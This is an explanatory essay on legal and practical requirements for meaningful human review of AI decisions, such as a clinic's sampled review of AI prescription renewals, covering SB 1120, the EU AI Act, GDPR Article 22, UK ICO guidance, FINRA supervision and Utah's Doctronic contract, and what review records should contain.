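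SB 1120 covers any software tool and, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, appears to cover reviews done after treatment too. Cigna's defenses of its batch denials, that PxDx was not AI and that the review took place after treatment, would therefore not take a system outside the law. Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials over two months. Five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time. SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case, but a doctor who hasn't opened the file can hardly have considered the patient's history.

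An insurer also can't solve the problem by delaying decisions. It must decide an ordinary request for future care within five business days, or within 72 hours if the patient's health is in serious and imminent danger.

The law is less clear about approvals. It doesn't explicitly bar software from approving requests, and it lets an insurer's other staff approve them. But it also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a qualified professional, and an approval could count as one. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2024) takes the broader view that a professional must make an individualized determination for each member of a plan. It seems more natural to read the requirement as covering only denials and modifications, because the clause about determinations refers back to a rule that restricts only those. On that reading, an insurer may automate approvals, but a qualified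 professional must decide whether to deny or modify a request.

Arizona's wording makes batch signatures harder to justify. Since July 2026, an insurer's medical director there has had to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

### Therapy and biometric identification

In Illinois, a licensed therapist may use AI to draft treatment plans if she reviews and approves each one. However, she may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, even if she reviews every conversation.

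The EU's AI Act requires two reviewers in one case, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a watch list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A wrong match can do serious harm in police, migration, border control and asylum work, but EU or national law may waive the requirement in these fields where it is considered disproportionate.

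The Act's recitals, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allow the system's own operator to be one of the two people who verify a match. Article 14(5) doesn't specify whether the second person may know the first one's answer. As with the clinic's second reader, the check is much less useful if the second person knows it. The rule also applies only to matches that someone wants to act on, so it can catch false matches but not missed ones.

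### What counts as meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises them or the person has given explicit consent. The conditions are stricter for health data.

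Regulators anticipated that organisations might try to avoid Article 22 by having someone sign every decision. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises their early advice that reviewers must check the system's recommendation and not routinely apply it. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for banks, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, even though the bank formally decided on the loan.

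The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerns decisions with no reviewer at all. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber's system deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or customers rated them too low. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), Uber told reporters that it had ended these practices by 2022 and now has people review suspensions. Because no one reviewed the decisions that led to the fine, it doesn't show how much review would have been enough. A 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in a separate case is more useful on that question, because it concerned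 deactivations in which Uber said its staff had taken part. The court found their part little more than symbolic.

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator until September 2026, explained what meaningful involvement requires in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must have the authority and discretion to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data on which the decision was based. The review must take place before the organisation applies the decision.

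The ICO applies these criteria to every decision about a person. It considers ad hoc spot checks insufficient because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. On this view, even a well-designed sample leaves the unreviewed decisions solely automated. The table shows how the draft criteria would apply to the clinic's arrangements if the clinic operated in Britain.

| Arrangement | Clinician's hours | Solely automated renewals |
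|---|---|---|
| Careful review of all, before release | 167 | 0 |
| Careful review of all, afterwards | 167 | 2,000 |
| Quick look at all, before release | 17 | Probably all 2,000 |
| Careful random 200, before release | 17 | 1,800 |
| The 380 readings divided by harm and reversibility | 32 | 1,840 |

The quick look fails the legal test because the clinician doesn't open the chart, so she can't take its contents into account. In the last row, she reads 160 renewals before release and 220 afterwards, but only the first 160 count towards the test. The arrangements therefore rank differently under the legal test than they do by number of escaped errors. She catches almost nine errors by reading the 380 renewals and 1.6 by reading the random 200, but reading the random 200 leaves slightly fewer renewals solely automated.

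The UK definition covers any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, whether good or bad, so it can include a renewal that gives the patient what she asked for. The general rule omits the word "adverse", which the parallel rule for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses to describe the legal effect. The ICO also lists access to medical interventions among the effects to consider. If an organisation can't confidently tell which people a decision affects significantly, it should apply the safeguards to everyone.

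### Sampling with safeguards

A solely automated decision can be lawful in Britain. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the new law as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The law firm Hogan Lovells stresses that this intervention, which comes after an automated decision, differs from the human involvement that stops a decision from being solely automated.

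The clinic faces a further hurdle because it uses health data. British law allows solely automated decisions based on such data in three situations, according to the ICO. The person may give explicit consent, or the decision may be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and in the last two cases there must also be a substantial public interest. A clinic that wanted to leave renewals unread would probably have to ask each patient. If the patients behind 200 renewals a month said no, the clinician would spend 17 hours reading those carefully before release, as much time as her whole random sample takes. (Data protection law isn't the only obstacle, since Utah had to suspend some of its own rules before its pilots could begin.)

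Many organisations seem to assume wrongly that their human review is meaningful. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that the ICO looked at recruitment and found that many employers' human review was inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied. These employers used automated decisions in hiring without the applicants' knowledge.

The ICO's reading is not yet binding. Its *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026) still described the ICO's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code will follow, and Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) expects courts to have to take it into account. In the EU, member states agreed in October on how they want to amend the GDPR. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that negotiations with the European Parliament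 can begin only when Parliament has its own position, so Article 22 still applies unchanged.

California's privacy regulator has written a similar test into its rules. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A decision that nobody reviews therefore counts as automated, even if the business reviews many others. The business must then give the people affected notice, an explanation if they ask for one and, with some exceptions, a way to opt out. These rules will matter more to employers, lenders and landlords than to the clinic, because the state's privacy law exempts most patient records.

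### Oversight without a rate

Apart from the two-person check, Article 14 of the AI Act does not specify how many reviewers are needed or what share of decisions they must review. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not help much, since wrong advice misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

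This wording does not rule out sampled review. A clinic with good evidence about its error rate could argue that a sample matches the risk of thyroid tablets, but it would struggle to argue this for blood thinners. The clinic also has time to collect the evidence, because the EU has postponed these requirements. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification and recruitment. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus compliance alert* gives 2 August 2028.

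### Percentages set by law

The US rule on rescreening cervical smears sets a minimum of 10%. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and prescribe, but many states require them to have an agreement with a physician, who may have to read some of their charts afterwards. Some states set the percentage of charts the physician must read.

In 2025, states differed in how many of a nurse practitioner's charts a physician had to review. Missouri required review of at least 10% of charts every 14 days, and at least 20% of those in which the nurse practitioner had prescribed controlled drugs, such as opioids. Tennessee required review of 20% of charts every 30 days, and of every chart with a controlled drug. Georgia required review of every chart with a controlled drug at least quarterly, every chart with an adverse outcome within 30 days of the outcome's discovery, and 10% of the rest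 at least once a year.

All three assign more review to cases where errors can do more harm, as the clinic does with blood thinners. But they also rely on percentages, and 10% of a small caseload is too few charts to reveal much. In Georgia, the physician might also not find a wrong decision until a year after it was made.

There is little evidence that requiring physicians to review nurse practitioners' charts improves care. Kurtzman and colleagues (2017) and Perloff and colleagues (2019) compared states that restrict nurse practitioners to different degrees, and neither study found clear evidence of better care in states with tighter restrictions. The states also differ in what nurse practitioners may prescribe and when they need a physician's agreement, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of chart review. Both studies used general measures of quality, which might not reflect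 the benefit of a physician occasionally catching a wrong prescription.

Even if chart review turned out to be useless, that would be a poor reason to leave an AI system's decisions unread. A chart the physician skips still records the decisions of a licensed clinician who saw the patient and can lose her licence, but if the clinic skips one of the AI system's renewals, nobody has read it.

### Whether a person is owed a human judgment

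Some supporters of these laws think people are owed a human judgment even when an AI system makes fewer errors than its reviewers. Others are concerned about accuracy. The California State Senate quotes backers of SB 1120 who said that an algorithm doesn't fully know a patient's medical history and can make erroneous or biased decisions. A better system with the full record would resolve those concerns. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch data protection authority, raises an objection that applies however good the system is. She says in IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) that a computer should not make decisions with major consequences for people on its own.

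The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that those who judge others should be people who could one day be judged themselves. A doctor who refuses a patient a treatment may later need it herself, or her mother may, so she has reason to take the refusal seriously. An AI system will never be a patient, however accurate it becomes. A person can also respond to circumstances that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee.

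Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, argued against a right to a human decision in 2020. Human judgment is often biased and hard to explain too, and he thought people would do better with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Requiring a human decision can also harm the people it is meant to protect. If the clinic's doctors got 2% of renewals wrong when they decided alone and the system got 1% wrong, having doctors decide every renewal alone would add 20 wrong renewals a month.

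A nominal review doesn't provide a human judgment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) uses the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which a person formally decides but mostly follows the system. It recommends that organisations presume a process to be automated where operators rely heavily on the system's recommendations, though it says it is not interpreting the law. A patient whose claim a doctor denied in a second received a letter with a doctor's signature, but no doctor had considered her case. Someone who believes in the right to a human decision should object to this more than to open automation, because a patient who thinks a person has already decided has no reason to ask for one.

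W. Nicholson Price II, a health law scholar, would rely less on individual review because he thinks most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate each AI recommendation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. In the long run, he wants regulators to test systems that work with little clinical supervision, and experts to audit random samples of their output. This would measure the systems' performance well, but patients outside the sample would get no human judgment.

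Patients have the strongest claim to a human judgment when they are refused something, because they lose out and may want to contest the decision. The clinic's clinician already reads every refusal before it takes effect. The claim is much weaker when the system approves a patient's request. A right to ask for a human judgment is also of little use to the patient whose blood thinner the system wrongly renewed, because she won't suspect a mistake. Someone else needs to catch the error, whether or not she has that right.

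### Who answers for an unread decision

Regulators pursue the organisation that uses the system. The Dutch authority fined Uber, and under SB 1120 California can impose penalties on a health plan that breaks the rules. The plan must name the professional responsible for a refusal, so that person is easy to find, but the act has no provision making him or her liable to the patient for damages. The rules in the table also don't establish whether the clinic, its clinician or the system's vendor would have to compensate a patient harmed by a renewal that complied with the rules but that nobody had read.

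The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. For products that reach the market after that date, the manufacturer is liable if a defect injures someone, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. So if a vendor's defective system renewed a prescription at the wrong dose and injured a patient, the vendor would owe the patient the same compensation even if the clinic had reviewed only one renewal in ten.

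## What the record of a review should contain

If a patient bleeds in August on a blood thinner that the system renewed in May, the clinic has to find out whether anyone read that renewal, what that person could see, and why the old dose was renewed. By then nobody is likely to remember. The clinic also needs records to estimate its error rate and to know when its written rule requires a return to full review. It should keep a separate record of each decision that a person reviewed, of the review arrangement, and of each decision that nobody read.

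### Each reviewed decision

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Case | Which patient and which renewal? |
| Model version | Is this the system the clinic uses today? |
| Inputs the system saw | Did the system have the facts it needed? |
| The system's output | What would have happened without a review? |
| What the reviewer opened | Could she have seen the error? |
| Reviewer's name and role | Was she qualified, and independent of the vendor? |
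| Start and end time | Did she have time to read the chart, and did she finish before release? |
| Reviewer's own judgment | What would she have decided by herself? |
| Result (accepted, changed, rejected) | Did the review alter anything? |
| Reason | Was the system wrong, or did she just prefer something else? |
| Follow-up | Did anyone repair the damage and remove the cause? |

US brokerage firms already have to record a few of these fields. FINRA, the body that oversees them, has a rule, *3110. Supervision*, that requires a licensed supervisor to review certain letters, emails and internal messages. The evidence of each review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and what the firm did about any significant regulatory problem. The rule also states, "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." Yet a supervisor who skims a message can leave the same evidence as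 one who reads it, because the rule doesn't require the firm to record how long the review took.

A supervisor may delegate some of this work to an assistant but remains responsible for it. If a nurse reads renewals on a clinician's behalf, the clinic should record both names. The name printed on the prescription isn't enough, because it may belong to a physician who never dealt with the patient. The contract between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic, which renews prescriptions by AI, allows for this, and the state has agreed not to discipline physicians solely for being the named prescriber.

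Medicare's rules for teaching physicians deal with a similar problem. Medicare generally pays a teaching physician for a visit that a trainee carried out only if the physician was present for the key part, and the medical record has to show this. For years, Medicare's claims manual gave "Agree with above" and "Seen and agree" as examples of unacceptable notes, because nobody could tell from them whether the physician had been there or had any part in the patient's care. Since 2019, a note by the trainee or a nurse can also establish that the physician was present. The clinic's software can log which parts of the chart the reviewer opens, which gives the clinic evidence that doesn't depend on her word.

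The EU's AI Act mainly requires records of what the system does. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs)". For most systems, it states the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but not which fields they must contain. Logs of remote biometric identification must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified it. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Both articles start to apply on the same postponed dates as the Act's rules on human oversight.

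None of these rules requires a record of the reviewer's own judgment. The clinic still has good reason to keep one, at least for dangerous drugs, because otherwise it can't tell a clinician who agreed with the system from one who deferred to it. Recording the system's inputs is just as important. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic's pilot should depend on access to patients' existing health records, which hold laboratory tests, allergies and notes of earlier visits. If the reviewer can see these records and the system can't, some of the system's errors will come from missing data, and a better model would not prevent them.

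The clinic might record its one serious error in May as shown below. Creatinine, which appears in the record, is a substance in the blood whose level rises as the kidneys fail.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | Renewal 0512-047, patient 3381, apixaban for atrial fibrillation |
| Model version | Renewal model 4.2, drug guidelines of 1 April |
| Inputs the system saw | Age 82; creatinine 1.1 mg/dL, ten months ago; current dose 5 mg twice a day |
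| The system's output | Renew 5 mg twice a day for 90 days; confidence 97% |
| What the reviewer opened | Medication list, laboratory results, last visit note |
| Reviewer's name and role | Dr Lund, supervising physician, employed by the clinic |
| Start and end time | 12 May, 09:12 to 09:18, before release |
| Reviewer's own judgment | 2.5 mg twice a day, entered at 09:15 before she saw the output |
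| Result | Changed |
| Reason | System error: creatinine was 1.9 on 6 May, and at her age that calls for the lower dose |
| Follow-up | Pharmacy has the new dose; patient informed; laboratory link under repair; search for similar renewals due 13 May |

Software can fill in the rows up to and including the times, and the clinician fills in the rest. The clinic can compare the inputs with the reason she gave and see that a test result reached the chart but not the system. Other patients may have the same problem, so correcting this one dose isn't enough.

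The reviewer first marks the reason for a disagreement as either "system error" or "difference of opinion". A clinician who would have renewed 60 tablets instead of 90 has not found an error, and the clinic would overestimate the system's error rate if it counted her objection as one.

### The arrangement

FINRA lets brokerage firms use a risk-based review system instead of examining every transaction in detail, if the system is reasonably designed and gives them enough information to concentrate on the areas with the most numerous and most serious potential violations. The firm has to put its choices in writing. According to FINRA's guidance page *Supervision*, the written procedures should name the people responsible for each review and describe what they do. A firm that doesn't review all its correspondence before sending it must train its staff in the procedures, document the training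 and check that staff follow the procedures.

A firm must inspect its ordinary branch offices at least every three years and explain in its procedures which factors it used to set the frequency. It may not let supervisors review their own activities or have their pay set by the people they supervise. If the firm is too small to avoid this, it must record why it can't and how its supervision still meets the rule. It must also keep earlier versions of its procedures, so an inspector can judge a review by the procedure in force at the time.

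The clinic can record its arrangement in a short list that nobody may overwrite. The list here follows the pass marks the clinic set for itself before it started.

| From | Coverage and selection | Set by | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | All 2,000 renewals, before release | Medical director | New system |
| 1 April | 380 a month: all blood thinners, other flagged renewals, a random 10% of the rest | Medical director | 16 errors caught in 2,000; the limit was 22 |
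| 3 June | All renewals again, for the next 500 | Medical director | Vendor updated the model |
| 10 June | Back to 380 a month | Medical director | 4 errors caught in 500; the limit was 7 |

Anyone investigating a renewal from May can see from this list whether somebody should have read it. The grounds also show whether the clinic reduced review because of the results or because the clinician was on holiday. A reduction due to holiday may be unavoidable, but the clinic should record that as the reason.

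Overall coverage is 380 of 2,000 renewals, or 19%, but hardly any drug on the list has that coverage, because the clinician reads every blood thinner renewal and one in ten renewals of most other drugs. The clinic should therefore record coverage for each group, counting the renewals she read, not the number she planned to read. If she could open only 171 of the 180 charts in the random sample, coverage of that group was 9.5%. Staff also keep the information needed to repeat the random draw.

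### Decisions that nobody read

When a renewal goes out without review, the clinic should save the case, the model version, the inputs and the output, as it does for a reviewed one. It should also save the confidence score, the result of each trigger rule, the renewal's chance of being selected for the random sample and the time of release. These records let the clinic explain later why the renewal went out and why no one reviewed it.

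The record has to include a saved copy of the inputs the system had, because a patient's chart can change after the decision. Suppose a laboratory takes a patient's blood on 3 May, the system renews her tablets on 5 May, and the test result is added to the chart on 9 May but dated 3 May. Anyone who opens the chart in August will see a bad result from two days before the renewal and conclude that the system ignored it. A saved copy would show that the result was not available to the system when it renewed the tablets.

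Running the old request again is a poor substitute for a saved record, because a language model may give a different answer the second time and the vendor may have withdrawn the old version. If the system wrote an explanation, the clinic should keep that too, but not treat it as a full account of why the system gave its answer. A language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer.

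The fields must also be searchable. Suppose the laboratory link was down for ten days, and about 540 renewals went out unread in that time. A search by drug and by missing test might find 40 that depended on a kidney test, which the clinician could read in a little over three hours. Without these fields, she would have to read all 540, which takes 45 hours. The clinic can test its records in advance by asking someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct a few unread renewals from three months ago.

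### What Utah's contract requires

Nonalgorithmic correctly reports, from Jaiswal and colleagues, that Utah has exempted Doctronic from the usual duty to keep and share its patients' medical records, though the exemption is narrower than this suggests.

Utah Code's *Scope of telehealth practice* (2023) requires anyone who offers health care at a distance to "generate, maintain, and make available" to each patient the patient's medical records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract exempts Doctronic's AI system from this duty. The same law requires a provider to document the patient's history and symptoms before prescribing. Under the contract, the system counts as having done so if it follows an agreed series of questions and checks. Utah's telehealth rule also requires providers to give patients a way to obtain a copy of their record, but regulators have agreed not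 to enforce the rule against Doctronic as long as the system meets its remaining telehealth obligations under the contract.

Utah Code still requires a telehealth provider to ask a patient who has a regular doctor whether to send that doctor a record or report of the treatment, and to send it within two weeks unless the patient objects. The contract does not lift this requirement, and Doctronic can hardly meet it without keeping some account of each renewal. All other laws that the contract doesn't expressly waive also still apply. These include *Utah Code Ann. § 78B-5-618*, which the contract doesn't mention and which lets patients inspect or copy the records that a health care provider holds on them. That law helps a patient only if the company is a health care provider under it and has a record to show her.

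Although the patient has lost one of her legal claims to a record of her own care, the contract still requires Doctronic to keep records that others can use to check the system. In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic promises that "Every decision point in the AI system will be logged and available for review". The proposal doesn't specify how long the company will keep the logs or who may see them. Doctronic also promises to store only the patient data needed for continuity of care and quality assurance.

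Each month, Doctronic must report to the state:

- how many renewal requests the system accepted and how many it denied
- how many of each a physician reviewed, with a separate agreement rate for acceptances and denials
- complaints, and trends that the company's physicians noticed
- excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, without patients' identities

It must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused. Separate agreement rates for renewals and referrals are a good idea. TechTarget reported that physicians agreed with the system far more often on renewals than on referrals to a clinician, and one combined rate would have hidden this difference.

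The contract's list does not include the time physicians spent on each case, their detection rate, the model version or how the company picks the cases they review. The state could ask for all of these, since the contract entitles it to any other relevant information, but so far it has asked for less. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that it and Doctronic had agreed to start with core safety measures and add economic and public health outcomes later. That order is sensible, but the physicians' detection rate should be one of the safety measures.

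### Records that mislead

A reviewer can tick a box labelled "I have reviewed the chart" in a second without reading the chart. At the software company described earlier, about half of the pull requests carried a human approval without a comment, and Cigna's denials carried a doctor's signature. Both kinds of record show who approved the decision but not whether that person read it.

Requiring a written reason for every decision doesn't help much, because a clinician who has to justify 368 acceptances a month will soon paste the same sentence into all of them. Many renewals are fine for the same reason, so identical reasons don't prove carelessness. They become suspicious when they don't match the chart, for example when "kidney function stable" appears on the record of a patient who has never had a kidney test.

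The clinic would do better to ask for a written reason only when the clinician changes or rejects a decision. When she accepts a decision involving a risky drug, she could enter one fact she has to look up, such as the date and value of the latest kidney test. Software can then compare her entry with the chart. This stops working if the form fills in the value or shows it next to the box.

An agreement rate near 100% is the most misleading entry in a review record. In the next table, a clinician at each of two clinics reviews all 2,000 renewals and rejects six. One clinic has an unusually accurate system and a careful reviewer, while the other has a system with the usual 1% error rate and a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each renewal.

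| | Accurate system, careful reviewer | Usual system, hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong renewals | 7.5 | 20 |
| Renewals rejected | 6 | 6 |
| Agreement rate | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Escaped errors | 1.5 | 14 |
| Typical review time | 5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Seeded cases caught, out of 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Escaped errors that come to light in a year, if one in ten does | about 2 | about 17 |

Review times are the easiest way to tell these clinics apart, because software records them anyway. They are better evidence of a bad review than of a good one, since nobody can check a chart in two seconds, but a renewal can stay open for five minutes while the clinician answers the telephone. Averages are especially easy to misread. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of 190 renewals and leaves ten others open for an hour and a half each, her average is about five minutes. The clinic should look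 at the median, which here is 30 seconds, and at which pages she opened. It shouldn't set a minimum time, because reviewers could meet it by waiting.

Seeded cases, the renewals with planted errors, directly measure what share of errors the reviewer catches. A clinician who catches 80% of errors will find at least 12 of 20 planted errors in 99 months out of 100, while one who catches 30% will do so about once in 200 months. The record of each seeded case needs a mark that the reviewer can't see, so that staff can leave the case out of the system's error count. If the clinician found 9 real errors and 16 planted ones and staff counted them together, they would attribute 25 errors to the system instead of 9.

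Checking later outcomes is the only one of these tests that uses the system's real mistakes and the harm they caused. But outcomes take time to appear, and many never come to light. If one escaped error in ten is discovered, the clinic with the hurried reviewer has almost a one-in-four chance of hearing of none in a given month. Over a year, the difference between 2 and 17 discovered errors would be hard to overlook, provided staff had linked each pharmacist's call and hospital admission to the renewal that led to it.

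A second clinician could also reread 200 accepted renewals without knowing that anyone had accepted them. If she caught 80% of the remaining errors, she would have a 68% chance of finding at least one at the clinic with the hurried reviewer, and an 11% chance at the other clinic. Rereading takes 17 hours, compared with 100 minutes for reviewing 20 seeded cases, and the clinic learns less from it in a single month. But she may find a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

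### One month's summary

The clinic's summary for May might record that the clinician divided her 380 readings by harm and reversibility, as described earlier, and also read 20 seeded cases.

| Entry | May |
|---|---|
| Decisions by the system | 2,000 (1,970 approvals, 30 refusals) |
| Model version | 4.2 all month |
| Read before release | 160: 100 blood thinners; 60 refusals, low-confidence decisions and queries |
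| Read within a week after release | 220: 40 thyroid tablets without a recent test; 180 picked at random from the other 1,800 |
| Released and never read | 1,620 |
| Approvals accepted | 340 of 350 (97%) |
| Refusals accepted | 28 of 30 (93%) |
| Objections | 12: 9 system errors, 3 differences of opinion |
| Errors found in each group | Blood thinners 2; refusals, low confidence and queries 5; thyroid tablets 1; random sample 1 |
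| Estimated errors in all 2,000 | About 23, with a range of 11 to 79 |
| Median review time | 4 minutes 40 seconds; 6 reviews took less than a minute |
| Seeded cases caught | 16 of 20 |
| Reports after release | 1, from a pharmacist, about an unread renewal |
| Still open | Search for other renewals affected by the laboratory link |

The estimate is (8 + 1 × 10) / 0.8, with the random sample weighted as before. The range would be wider still if it allowed for uncertainty in the detection rate.

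From the agreement rates alone, a manager would know only that the clinician accepted about 97% of what she read. From the rest of the summary, the manager can tell that she took her time and caught most of the planted errors, so the high rate probably isn't due to inattention. If in June agreement rose to 99%, the median time fell to one minute and she caught only 7 of the 20 planted errors, June would look better on agreement alone, but the full summary would be evidence that her reviewing had become worse.

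### What the records cost

If the clinician needs half a minute to fill in her part of each record, the records for 380 renewals will take her about three hours a month. In full review they would take almost 17 hours, enough time to read another 200 renewals carefully. Every field she fills in by hand therefore reduces the number of errors she can catch. The clinic should automate whatever it can and ask for her own judgment only where an error would be dangerous. Recording her judgment on the blood thinners, at a minute each, would take 100 minutes a month.

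The records also create a second store of sensitive patient information. The clinic can limit this by saving only the inputs the system used, not the whole chart, and by replacing names with case numbers in its summaries. The records also contain information about the clinician, including her review times. The clinic records these times to guard against hurried reviews, so managers would defeat that purpose if they used them to demand faster work. The clinician should know what the clinic records and who may see it.

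The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for the clinic. By the earlier estimate, a clinic that reads 200 random renewals a month needs almost five months to notice that its error rate has doubled. It would then have about a month to trace the first affected patients before deleting their records, and with bad luck it would notice only after deleting them. A more useful model is FINRA's general requirement that firms keep their inspection reports for at least three years. The clinic could delete bulky or especially sensitive material, such as photographs of identity cards, sooner if it no longer needs it.

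Some clinics will hesitate to keep detailed records because a patient's lawyer could ask for them. A log showing that a clinician spent 20 seconds on a blood thinner renewal would be damaging in court, but one showing that she spent six minutes, opened the right pages and gave a sensible reason would help her. She can't have that helpful evidence without the risk that a log will be damaging. Without logs, the clinic has only a signature to show that anyone read the chart.

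Utah gives some protection to documents that help health professionals evaluate and improve care. According to *The Duty to Record* (2025), guidance for psychologists from The Trust, a malpractice insurer, this covers only documents prepared specifically for that purpose, not those that might later be used for it. On that reading, a Utah clinic might be able to keep its analysis of seeded cases out of a lawsuit, but probably not the record of a patient's renewal. The clinic should ask a lawyer before relying on this, and keep the two kinds of document separate from the start.

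Reports to a regulator can become public. In its contract with Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy warns that the state's public-records law may apply to records the office holds, and journalists have already obtained the company's data. A company that expects publicity may be tempted to record fewer disagreements or grade them as less serious. A regulator can guard against this by requesting a random sample of full records, with patients' identities removed, and having its own clinicians grade them.
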